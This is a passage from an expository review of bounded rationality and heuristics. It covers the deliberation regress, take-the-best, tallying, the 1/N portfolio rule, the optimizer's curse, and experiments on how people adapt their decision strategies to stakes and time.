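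Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) describes a similar failure in the laboratory. People had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols were of one kind. Always naming the common symbol would have made them right 70% of the time. Instead they looked for a pattern, which is usually a good habit but doesn't help with a random sequence. They named each symbol about as often as it appeared, and were right only 58% of the time.

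Thorstad gives a more serious example, of a mother who is busy at work and worried about food, schooling and the electricity bill. She borrows too much, cannot repay it, and loses the family's home. Some psychologists argue that poor people reasonably give most of their attention to urgent needs, which leaves them little for the long-term cost of a loan. This is a case of rational irrationality only if the loan was a bad choice given what she knew at the time, since a good choice can also end in eviction.

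### Judging the act by the method

One way to remove the contradiction is to say an act is rational whenever it results from a rational method. Thorstad finds this view in Simon's idea of procedural rationality, which depends on whether the agent deliberated appropriately. Simon contrasted it with substantive rationality, which depends only on whether an act suits the agent's goals and circumstances. For example, if someone wants the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements, the right choice depends on the prices and contents of the available foods, not on how she finds it. But Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution that nobody could find with an acceptable amount of effort. For a delivery driver with many stops, he thought a theory of rationality should look for efficient ways of finding good routes rather than for the best route.

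If the method settles whether an act is rational, a rule that is right to follow can never produce a wrong act. That sounds reasonable for a driver who uses a good method and misses a slightly shorter route. It sounds less reasonable for the bet on the ball, because people who see their mistake usually take back their answer. Simon's two terms would let us call the bet procedurally rational and substantively irrational, but then the method would no longer settle whether the act was rational.

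This approach also needs an account of what makes the method rational. If the answer is that a rational method produced it, the regress is back. Lipman tries to end the regress mathematically. In his example, an agent can take $100 or choose an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She knows the number, and whether it is prime follows from that, but she can't tell whether it is. Lipman treats this like uncertainty about the weather. She considers both answers possible, although one is logically impossible.

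She can also try to work out the answer, which adds to her options. She may not know whether her calculator is up to the job, so she could buy a book of algorithms, and that adds another option. Lipman asks whether a list of options can ever be complete, so that it already includes every way of reducing her uncertainty about the options on it. In symbols, he looks for a set $O$ such that

$$O = D(U(O))$$

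Here $U(O)$ is the agent's uncertainty about the options in $O$ ($U$ does not stand for utility), and $D$ gives the options she has when facing that uncertainty. Lipman proves that such a set always exists, but reaching it may take a transfinite sequence of levels, one that continues beyond all the levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the set is complete, the agent takes the option that seems best to her, and there is no higher level at which she could have chosen badly.

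Thorstad doubts that transfinite sequences have much to do with the problems that limited people face. Lipman had already answered part of this objection by pointing out that the economist works through the sequence to build the model, while the agent just does what seems best to her. That is a good defence of the model as a way of predicting behaviour, but the agent gets no advice from it. Lipman allows that the agent's perceptions may be totally inaccurate, so in his model someone who feels sure that the ball costs 10 cents makes no mistake by betting on it.

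Others have tried to show that thinking at higher and higher levels eventually leads back to the same ordinary act. According to Thorstad, the economist Philippe Mongin found that this works only if the agent's method picks the same act whatever the evidence, which is usually a bad way to decide.

### Settling for good enough

By Slote's standard, an act is right if it is good enough, which removes many of the conflicts between method and act. The woman's hotel room was satisfactory, so both her method and her booking pass. A good rule can still produce a wrong act, but only if the result is unsatisfactory. The drawback is that, by the same standard, the home-seller who turns down free money also acts rightly.

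The philosopher Jon Elster used satisficing to stop the regress. He argued that at some level the agent should stop deliberating, act, and accept a satisfactory result. Every limited agent has to stop somewhere, but Thorstad points out that nothing guarantees her a satisfactory result. A saver who picks a sum without thinking may pick one far too small. If she satisfices instead, she needs a minimum acceptable pension, an order in which to look at the options, and a rule for changing the minimum if nothing meets it. She still has to decide how long to think about each of these.

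Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, calls the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem". He treats each analysis of a decision as an argument that a fuller analysis may defeat. For example, he considers whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or a cheap car, where renting the cheap car is worth 2. Renting the Alfa is worth 10 if his department pays, which has a 0.4 chance, and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, so he should rent it. Then he remembers that his head of department won't like it. The two values fall to 8 and −4, the expected utility falls to 0.8, and he should take the cheap car. If he had run out of time before thinking of his head of department, he would have acted on the best argument he had. Loui accepts that the highest level of reasoning will not be optimal, because at some level "one has to take one's chances".

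In a similar proposal by Ortega and colleagues, an agent tries to maximise $U$, runs out of resources at a moment it could not predict, and acts on the best plan it has found. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have weighed the plan's value against the effort of thinking, although it never calculated that effort.

Both proposals explain how thinking can end without a decision to end it, but not why it should end at a good point. The newspaper company has a deadline at 5 a.m., but the saver could go on comparing pensions for years.

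### Judging each level separately

Thorstad's own answer is to judge the act, the method and the choice of method separately, treating the best available option as the rational one in each case. The effort of thinking matters when judging a method but not when judging an act, because a hotel room is no worse for being hard to find. Thorstad adds that philosophers should give at least as much attention to how people decide as to what they do.

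On this view, it can be right to follow a rule even when the act it produces is wrong. Knight's remark no longer contradicts itself, because the policy is rational even though the bet is irrational. Whether we assess the act or the way the person decided can change what we think she is owed. Suppose someone believes that society owes people a home unless they lost it through their own irrational choices. He will say that society owes the mother nothing if he looks at her loan, but that it owes her a home if he looks at how she divided her attention. Thorstad's emphasis on how people decide favours the second verdict. He also argues that the loan itself must have been irrational, since her family can blame her for it. That argument is weak, because people can resent the harm someone caused them without thinking she was irrational.

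Thorstad answers the regress by saying that the saver faces several separate problems and doesn't need to solve them all together. She faces a problem only if she can choose among its options for reasons, and most people probably can't do that beyond the first few levels. Even if she could deliberate at the twelfth level, it would probably be rational not to. At the lower levels, she doesn't need a theory of her own mind, because a feeling of doubt may be enough to prompt her to check an answer.

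This works because meeting a standard doesn't require following a procedure. The saver's method can be the best one available even if she never compared it with any other. The regress begins only if we assume that a rational choice must be reached by reasoning, and Thorstad doesn't assume that.

His standard for acts is strict, though. By that standard, a delivery driver acts irrationally if she takes any route except the best one, even one that takes only a minute longer. Thorstad suggests that we could treat rationality as a matter of degree, so that her choice of route would be highly but not fully rational.

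Thorstad and Lipman also differ over what counts as an excuse. Someone who carries an umbrella isn't irrational if the day turns out dry, because she couldn't know the weather. In Lipman's model, not having worked something out excuses an agent in the same way. This seems right for the 500-digit number, which she could hardly test by hand, but wrong for the bat-and-ball problem, which she could solve in seconds. To treat the two cases differently, we would have to judge the act partly by how hard the answer was to find, which Thorstad's separation of levels rules out.

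### Choosing the rule in advance

The agent can avoid the regress if something else has already chosen its rule. Bounded optimality, the standard Russell and Subramanian proposed for whole programs, leaves that choice to a designer. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) quotes a related definition by the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein, who calls an agent rational within its limits if it controls its own thinking in the best possible way, given how it thinks. His definition does not specify who must find that way, so a designer can do it before the agent has to act. Callaway and colleagues, for example, trained their stock-forecasting program in advance, so it needs only a quick estimate to decide whether to get another clue. Loui also says that good strategies should be distinguished from bad ones beforehand.

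Evolution and learning can do the same for people. Evolution doesn't deliberate, so it faces no regress, and someone who repeats what worked last time hardly deliberates either. A designer does face one, because she has to decide how long to look for a better rule, but she can spread the time she spends over many uses. If she spends 100 hours finding a rule that saves a minute each time, the time saved equals the time spent after 6,000 uses. If the program will run a million times, she doesn't need to know whether 100 hours was exactly right.

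Russell and Subramanian compare their approach with a change in moral philosophy, from judging single acts by their results to judging general policies. (Philosophers made that change because individual and social interests conflict, not because good acts are hard to compute.) Likewise, a program can be the right one to run even if some of its decisions are poor, such as using the rule of thumb for the occasional mortgage.

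Choosing a rule in advance works best for decisions that come up often and whose results soon become clear. The retirement saver may make her choice only 40 times in her life, and she won't know how well she chose until it is too late to change anything. She can't learn a good rule by trial and error, and pensions are too recent for people to have evolved one. Her best hope is to adopt a rule from someone who has studied many savers, but then she has to decide whom to trust.

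## When do simple rules beat full calculation even if thinking is free?

So far, the case for heuristics has rested on the time and effort that thinking takes. But even if the retirement saver had a computer that could calculate anything instantly and for free, she might still do better with a simple rule, because the computer would have to work from estimates that can be wrong. If she has only a few past cases to learn from, a detailed calculation may be based on coincidences in those cases rather than real patterns.

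Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe many less-is-more effects, in which extra information or computation makes a judgement less accurate even when it takes no effort. They claim that there is often a point beyond which more information does harm, though they don't claim that less is always better. People who rely on heuristics may therefore save effort without losing accuracy.

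### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average, over all the data samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

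For example, suppose the owner of a new café wants to predict how many customers will come tomorrow. The true average, which she doesn't know, is 100 a day, and the daily numbers have a standard deviation of 30. She could use the average of the days she has been open, or follow another owner's rule of thumb and expect 110. Random daily variation adds 900 to the expected squared error of both methods, so they differ only in bias and variance. The rule has a bias of 10, so its squared bias is 100, and its variance is zero because it ignores her data. Her own average has no bias, but after $n$ days its variance is $900/n$. After four days that is 225, so the rule is better. The two methods tie after nine days, and after that her average is better.

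The same thing happens with more complicated predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomial curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using random samples of 30 days. Curves of higher degree can bend more often, so they matched the sampled days more closely, but a curve of degree 4 was best at predicting new observations. Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a climate whose true pattern was a curve of degree 3. A curve of degree 2 made better predictions than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve can match the true pattern exactly, because the degree 10 curve bent to fit the noise.

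### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things has more of some quality, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, which are facts that point towards one answer or the other. One cue for a city's size is whether it has a football team in the top league. The rule has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is the share of past cases it got right, leaving out those where it favoured neither side.
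2. Stop at the first cue that favours one side.
3. Choose that side, and ignore the remaining cues.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) gives a small numerical example that we can read as five football matches between teams A and B. Each cell shows which team the cue favours.

| Match | More league points | More recent goals | Playing at home | Winner |
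|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | Neither | B |
| 2 | B | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | Neither | Neither | A |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | B | A |

League points predicted the winner in four of five matches, so their validity is 4/5. Goals differed between the teams in four matches and predicted the winner in three of them, so their validity is 3/4. Playing at home predicted the winner in only one of three matches, so the cue is more useful reversed. On this evidence, playing away has a validity of 2/3.

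Now suppose A has more points before the next match, but B has scored more goals and is at home. Take-the-best compares points, picks A and stops. Another heuristic, tallying, gives each cue one vote. If playing at home is an advantage, as it usually is in football, tallying picks B by two votes to one.

Linear regression, the standard statistical method, gives each cue a weight. It chooses the weights that together best fit the past matches, which accounts for overlap between cues, such as the tendency of teams with many goals to have many points. For these five matches, the weights are 0.37 for points, 0.40 for goals and −0.34 for playing at home. A scores 0.37 − 0.40 + 0.34 = 0.31, so regression picks A.

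If B had won match 5, the weight for goals would be −0.40 instead of 0.40, and the weight for playing at home would be 0.63 instead of −0.34. The weights have high variance, since changing one result reverses the sign of two of the three. Take-the-best is also sensitive to that result, because playing at home would now have the highest validity, 2/3, and the rule would pick B. Tallying with directions fixed in advance would give the same answer whatever happened in the five matches. It therefore has no variance, but it will be badly biased if one cue matters far more than the others.

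### How the rules did on real data

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that giving every predictor equal weight, known as tallying, predicts almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. The comparison was slightly unfair to regression, though, because the researchers cross-validated only regression, fitting it to half of the cases and testing it on the other half.

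In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared two heuristics, take-the-best and tallying, with regression on 20 data sets. One question was which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, regression fitted the known cases best, but both heuristics were more accurate on new ones, on average. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, while the other two methods used 7.7. When Gigerenzer's team asked audiences at talks to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and none expected it to do better.

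Beating regression is a fairly weak test. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and three other complex methods on the city-population problem. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more. Brighton objected that each method had been tested on all the cities, including the ones it had learned from, which favours methods that fit old cases closely. When he repeated the comparison and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

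Gigerenzer helped to invent take-the-best, so it is useful that two researchers at his own institute later reported less flattering results. Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, used 63 data sets from fields such as medicine, sport and transport, each with between 13 and 601 objects to compare. They trained each method on half of the objects and tested it on the rest:

| Method | Average accuracy on new cases |
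|---|---|
| Logistic regression (regression for yes-or-no outcomes) | 74.7% |
| Decision tree (a branching series of questions learned from data) | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| The single best cue, with random guesses for ties | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

With this much data, the complex methods did slightly better than the simple ones. With very few training cases, tallying was generally the most accurate. The 1999 result therefore doesn't extend to every dataset, but a person who uses take-the-best instead of logistic regression would get only about four fewer answers right in a thousand.

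Simple rules do well early on because they need little learning. Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time, but someone doesn't know which way it points. After seeing one past case, she has an 80% chance of choosing the right direction, so her chance of judging a new case correctly is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After three cases it is about 74%, and more experience can't take it above 80%. Şimşek and Buckmann also use this fast learning to answer critics who say that take-the-best relies on a lot of hidden calculation. By one critical paper's count, ranking the cues for German city sizes takes 30,627 comparisons, but a small sample of them gives a usable ranking.

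A further test isolates the effect of ignoring overlap between cues. A "greedy" version of take-the-best picks the first cue in the usual way, then picks each later cue using only the cases that earlier cues left undecided. It fits past data better. But in 35 of the 63 data sets, Şimşek and Buckmann found that ordinary take-the-best was more accurate on new cases at some sample sizes and never less accurate. There was no difference in 22, the greedy version did better in four, and in two the more accurate version changed as the sample grew.

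Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the same two versions of take-the-best in two artificial environments where they could measure bias and variance separately. Variance accounted for almost all of the difference in performance. In one environment, the greedy version performed better because it had lower variance, even though ordinary take-the-best had no bias there. So a simple rule can lose even in an environment that seems to suit it.

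### Splitting money equally

The retirement saver has to divide her money among several funds. In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to do this optimally for an investor who cares only about the average return and how much returns vary. His method requires estimates of each fund's expected return, its volatility, and its correlation with every other fund. For 25 funds, that means 350 estimates, 300 of them correlations. The simplest alternative is to put an equal share in each of the $N$ funds, which requires no estimates. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that Markowitz used this rule for his own retirement savings.

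*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) compared the equal split with 14 versions of the optimising method on seven sets of monthly returns. Several of these were designed to cope with errors in the estimates. The paper judged each strategy by its return relative to its risk, the safe return that an investor would value equally, and how much trading it needed. None of the 14 versions was consistently better than the equal split.

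They give a simple example of what goes wrong. Two assets both have a true average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. Suppose an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. For two equally volatile assets with expected returns $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the optimal share of the first is

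$$w_1 = \frac{\mu_1 - \rho\mu_2}{(1-\rho)(\mu_1+\mu_2)} = \frac{0.09 - 0.99 \times 0.08}{0.01 \times 0.17} \approx 6.35$$

Under this method, she would therefore put 635% of her money into the first asset and raise the extra by selling borrowed units of the second. With ten years of data, her estimate of the difference between the two average returns would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so an error of one point would not be unusual.

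DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic optimising method would need before it could be expected to beat an equal split. For figures typical of the US stock market, it needs more than 3,000 months (250 years) of returns with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. Optimising is more likely to win when there are few assets, a long history, and a large true difference between the best portfolio and the equal one.

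Gigerenzer has used the 500-year figure to promote simple rules, but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research behind it is more complicated than the story suggests. The figure applies to 50 assets and the basic method, and DeMiguel and colleagues say they use the equal split as a benchmark and don't recommend it. But their general finding does not seem to depend on a lucky choice of data. Li studied how the selection of data sets affects the comparison and found that Markowitz-style rules significantly beat the equal split in no more than 10% of data sets.

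The result of an equal split also depends on which funds are on the list. If a pension plan offers nine share funds and one bond fund, an equal split puts 90% of a saver's money in shares, whether or not she wants that much risk.

### The optimiser's curse

Even when an optimiser makes a good choice, it will usually turn out worse than she predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose she estimates the values of three options that are all truly worth 0, and her errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but she picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such errors is usually above zero.

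To find the average overshoot for $n$ options, let $\varphi(x)$ be the density of the normal distribution at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ the chance that an error falls below $x$. Any of the $n$ errors may be the highest, and the other $n-1$ must then lie below it, so

$$E[\text{highest}] = n\int x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}dx = n(n-1)\int \varphi(x)^2\,\Phi(x)^{n-2}dx$$

The second step is integration by parts, which works because the derivative of $\varphi(x)$ is $-x\varphi(x)$. With three options, the integral contains $\varphi(x)^2\Phi(x)$. Since $\varphi(x)^2$ is symmetrical around zero, $\Phi(x)$ can be replaced by its average, one half. The integral of $\varphi(x)^2$ is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, so the answer is

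$$6 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85$$

With ten options, the overshoot is about 1.54, which has to be calculated numerically. With 30 it is about 2.04.

Suppose a woman spends two hours comparing ten equally good phone plans, and the errors in her estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $20. The plan she picks will look, on average, about $31 better than it is. If she values her time at $15 an hour, she will conclude that the comparison was just about worth the $30 of time she spent on it, even though it gained her nothing.

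The agent overestimates her choice by less when some options really are better than others. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for this because the original simulation contained an error. If three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 on average (the original paper reported 0.22). If they are two standard deviations apart, she picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.21.

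The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse distorts the forecast but not necessarily the decision. The woman loses nothing by picking one of ten equal plans, as long as she doesn't rely on the $31. But when some estimates are less reliable than others, the highest one often belongs to the option she knows least about, and choosing that option can be a mistake. Companies bidding for a building contract face a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the lowest bidder has often underestimated its costs.

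Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, which means that the agent combines each estimate with what she believed beforehand. Suppose she thinks that options of this kind have an average value of $m$, and that their true values have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around it. If an estimate $V$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and everything is normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

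$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m)$$

For example, suppose that projects of a certain kind earn 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A manager estimates that project A will earn 16, but the error in this estimate has a standard deviation of 4. She estimates that project B will earn 14, with an error standard deviation of 1. The corrected values are 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 11.2 for A and 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 for B, so she should choose B.

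The corrected estimates are right on average, even for the project she picks, if her prior beliefs are right. A correction based on wrong beliefs may not help. A manager who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 6 would correct A to about 14.2 and B to about 13.9, and would still choose A. In the example of the three equal options, $\tau$ is zero, so the right correction is to ignore the estimates. An investor who splits her money equally acts as if $\tau$ were zero for her funds too.

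### Is it ever best to ignore information?

People can sometimes benefit from lacking information. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a visitor at Wimbledon in 2003 who has to bet on Andy Roddick or Tommy Robredo and has heard only of Roddick. She uses the recognition heuristic, which is to bet on the player whose name she knows, and she wins. This rule predicted Wimbledon matches in 2003 and 2005 at least as accurately as the official rankings and the seedings did.

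Suppose someone predicting the winners of tennis matches has heard of five out of ten players. In 25 of the 45 possible matches, she recognises exactly one player. She uses the recognition heuristic, which means picking the player she recognises, and let's assume this is right 80% of the time. In ten matches she recognises both players and uses what little she knows about tennis, which makes her right 60% of the time. In the last ten she recognises neither and guesses. Overall, she is right in 69% of matches. If she had heard of all ten players but learned nothing else, she would be right in only 60%, because she could never use the recognition heuristic.

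This doesn't show that throwing information away is the best policy, because a fan who has heard of all ten players could ask a friend which names she recognises, and would then have both kinds of evidence. Parpart and colleagues show more generally that heuristics are extreme cases of Bayesian methods, and that less extreme versions do better.

Their starting point is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It chooses the set of weights $w$ that minimises

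$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \theta\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how badly the weighted cues $Xw$ match the past outcomes $y$, and the second adds up the squares of the weights. When $\theta$ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger $\theta$ is equivalent to a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero.

Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the agent knows which way each cue points, so no weight can be negative. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and the ratios between them approach one. Only these ratios affect which side wins, so an infinitely strong prior produces tallying. A second model, with a prior that the cues don't overlap, produces take-the-best in the same way.

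Parpart and colleagues tested a range of priors on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. In all 20, and for both models, a prior of medium strength predicted better than an infinitely strong one. Ordinary regression also beat tallying in the first model. They attributed this to the assumption about cue directions, which meant that regression could no longer lose by getting a direction wrong. When regression had to learn the directions, they also found less-is-more effects. In the house-price data set, take-the-best beat regression when each learned from 20 comparisons, but lost when each learned from 100.

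If thinking is free and the agent has the right prior, she should therefore use all the information she has and give weak evidence little weight. This is a good reason to doubt that simplicity itself makes predictions accurate, but it is less useful to an agent who has to decide how strong her prior should be. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength by comparing accuracy on the test cases, which she can't see in advance. Some of the optimising strategies that failed to beat the equal split were also Bayesian, so adding a prior is not enough if it doesn't suit the problem. For Savage's picnic, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes, it is hard to see where the right prior would come from.

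Parpart and colleagues leave open which method people use. Someone who seems to follow take-the-best may be using a subtler method that usually gives the same answer.

### Which method suits which environment?

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which someone uses it its ecological rationality. Their research and the contests above suggest some rough guidelines:

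| Feature of the problem | Favours a simple rule | Favours full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Few, such as ten or fewer per cue | Many |
| Predictability | Low or moderate | High |
| Overlap between cues | Large, so that extra cues add little | Small, so that each cue adds something |
| Importance of cues | One dominates (take-the-best), or all matter about equally (tallying) | Several matter, but to different degrees |

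The last row follows from arithmetic. If the true weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as adding up all the weights. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the second and third cues together outweigh the first, so take-the-best will sometimes give a different answer.

Many shop managers treat a customer as inactive if she hasn't bought anything for nine months. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a study in which this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model that used more information about their purchases.

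An agent can find out some of this before she chooses a method. She can compare the number of past cases with the number of quantities she would have to estimate, as the saver could have done with her 25 funds. If she has enough cases, she can also set some aside, fit each method to the rest, and see which better predicts the ones she set aside. This leaves fewer cases for fitting, and it can't detect small differences without many test cases. Suppose two methods disagree on one case in ten, and one is 0.4 percentage points more accurate, which is the gap between logistic regression and take-the-best in Şimşek and Buckmann's results. She would need about 25,000 test cases for the gap to be twice its standard error, and by then it would hardly matter which method she used.

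Such tests also rely on the future resembling the past. If an investor waited 250 years for enough data, most of the companies she had studied would no longer exist. Changes like this can also ruin a simple rule, for example if customers start to shop once a year instead of once a month.

Someone new to a task may have no past cases to learn from and may not know which cues are most valid. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a version of take-the-best for this situation. The person checks cues in any order and stops when two of them favour the same option. The rule works well if cues are easy to check, and in experiments a substantial proportion of people used it while a problem was new to them.

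## Do people think harder when it pays to?

If people use heuristics to save time, effort or money, they should think more when the stakes rise and less when thinking takes more of any of these. They should also switch methods when the situation changes, because no single heuristic is best everywhere. Psychologists and economists have tested both predictions by varying the stakes, the time available or the price of information.

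### Fifteen seconds to choose a gamble

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, first used a computer to simulate ten rules for choosing among options with several features. They measured the effort of each rule by counting simple steps, such as reading a number or comparing two. For each option, the most thorough rule, weighted adding, multiplies each feature's value by its importance and adds up the results. They scored its choices as 100% accurate and random choices as 0%.

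With no time limit, some rules that took fewer steps were nearly as accurate as weighted adding. When one feature mattered far more than the others, picking the option that was best on that feature was about 90% accurate and took about 40% as many steps as weighted adding. When the features mattered more equally, adding them up without weights could reach 89% accuracy with about half the steps.

Payne and colleagues then stopped each rule after 50 steps. Weighted adding needs about 400 steps for eight options with eight features, so it often ran out of steps and chose the best option it had evaluated so far. In one type of problem its accuracy fell to about 20%. Elimination by aspects lost much less accuracy, falling from 69% to 56% on average. This rule drops every option that falls below a cutoff on the most important feature, then does the same with the next feature, until one option is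 left. When time is very short, looking quickly at all the options usually works better than studying a few carefully.

To see whether people adapt in this way, Payne and colleagues asked 16 Duke University students to make 40 choices each, always among four gambles with four possible outcomes. The students could win up to $9.99. Boxes on a screen hid the probabilities and payoffs, and a box opened only while the student pointed the mouse at it, so the computer could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long.

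Half of the choices had a 15-second limit. Under the limit, students opened boxes about 17 times per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each look instead of 0.67. They also gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome. They seemed to switch from studying one gamble at a time to comparing all the gambles on one outcome, but this change fell just short of statistical significance. Ten other students, who had a 25-second limit, worked faster but didn't change their strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then narrow their attention, and change their method only if that isn't enough.

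Anyone with only 15 seconds will open fewer boxes, so opening fewer is weak evidence that people weigh the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes. The differences between types of gamble are stronger evidence. In half of the problems, some outcomes were much more likely than others. In those problems, students spent 44% of their looking time on the most likely outcome, compared with 34% in the rest, and they more often compared the gambles one outcome at a time. Nothing forced them to do this, and it was the better approach in the simulation.

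They also needed practice. In the first 20 choices they did much worse with the time limit than without it, but in the last 20 they did about equally well.

In a later study, *When time is money*, people lost money the longer they took to decide, instead of facing a fixed time limit. They generally adapted to this as well. But when delay was costly, people aiming for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than people aiming to save effort, presumably because they kept deliberating after further delay cost more than the extra accuracy was worth.

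### Comparing people with the best heuristics

Psychologists had already thought of the ten rules in the simulation, and there might be better ones. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) searched for the best heuristic in each of 50 versions of the gambling task, using the same kind of program that learned when to buy another clue about a stock. They then gave the task to 2,368 people, about 47 for each version, and each person made 20 choices among six gambles.

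In most versions, people gave up points for every payoff they uncovered. The versions differed in how many points this took, how large the stakes were, and how much more likely some outcomes were than others.

The program rediscovered take-the-best and weighted adding, and it found two heuristics that Krueger and colleagues believe were new. The first combines take-the-best with satisficing. For example, if a ball drawn from an urn is red 85% of the time, a player uncovers the gambles' payoffs for red one at a time, finds −40, then 15, then 130, and takes the third gamble without looking further. The second heuristic starts the same way but then also checks the payoffs for the next most likely colour on the gambles that look promising.

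People used all four heuristics, and mostly switched between them in the same way as the program. When information cost more, they uncovered less of it and relied more on the first new heuristic. When the stakes were higher, they uncovered more and used the second new heuristic more often. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, they switched to take-the-best.

They still earned only 57.1% as many points as the program, and on average uncovered 3.8 fewer payoffs per choice. Krueger and colleagues divide the gap in points as follows:

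| Cause | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong heuristic for the problem | 63.0% |
| Costs of clicking and thinking, beyond the price in points | 23.0% |
| Using the right heuristic badly | 7.2% |
| Not choosing the best gamble, given what they had uncovered | 6.8% |

More than half of the first item comes from a fifth strategy, picking a gamble without uncovering anything, which the program never used. People often did this when the outcomes were about equally likely, while the program usually used the more thorough of the two new heuristics in those cases. Some people may have given up on the harder problems.

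The second item, the 23%, is an effect of thinking costs only if people were right to stop when they did, because Krueger and colleagues chose the extra cost that made the program uncover as little as people did. They acknowledge that people may just have gathered too little information. Inferring the cost of thinking from the behaviour it is supposed to explain is an old problem, but here it affects only that 23% of the gap.

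### Habits carried from game to game

People also adapt to the kinds of problem they have met before. *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games* (Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2023) illustrates this with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both pick the first option and 4 if both pick the second. If they pick differently, the one who picked the second gets 9 and the other gets nothing.

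Suppose Lucy is used to games in which the players have shared interests. She habitually looks for the outcome that is best for both, so she picks the first option, even though the second would pay her more whatever the other player did. Rodney is used to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He habitually looks for the highest guaranteed payoff, which is 4 for the second option and 0 for the first. He picks the second, perhaps without ever noticing that it pays more whatever the other player does. Both avoid the effort of working out what the other player will do.

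In the experiment, 600 people each played 50 different games online. For some participants, an outcome that was good for one player was usually good for both, while for the rest it was usually bad for the other player. Four of the games, all in the last 20 rounds, were the same for everyone, and the two groups played them differently, as Callaway and colleagues had predicted.

They also built a model in which people use the heuristics that earn the most in their own group's games, after subtracting the cost of thinking. It predicted the most common choice 88% of the time, compared with 80% for a model in which people reason about how their opponents reason. The model used the same costs of thinking for both groups, so it couldn't explain the difference between them by assuming that one group found thinking harder.

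This supports the idea that people learn which heuristics work in their surroundings. It also means they will make predictable mistakes, as Lucy did, when a new game looks like the old ones but has different payoffs.

### How chess professionals use their time

Professional chess players have had far more practice at their task than the people in any of these experiments. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) studied more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 professional games played between 2014 and 2017. They used a very strong chess program to judge each move. For comparison, they had a second program, limited to roughly the players' own strength, choose a move in the same positions.

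The professionals spent more time on complex positions, as they should if thinking helps more there. They moved faster when they were well ahead or well behind. In complex positions they chose different moves from the second program more often, but their moves were not consistently worse. They played worse when they had little time left.

Faster moves were also better on average, but this doesn't show that a player who is stuck would do better to hurry. A player will make a strong move if she sees one straight away and otherwise keep looking, so the time she takes partly reflects how hard she finds the position. An outside measure of complexity won't fully capture that difficulty. The pattern fits Strittmatter and colleagues' view that good players rely heavily on intuition and experience.

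### A month's income for a right answer

The chess players and gamblers adjusted their thinking to the problem, though imperfectly. If too little effort also explained the classic errors of judgement, a large enough reward should remove most of them. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi.

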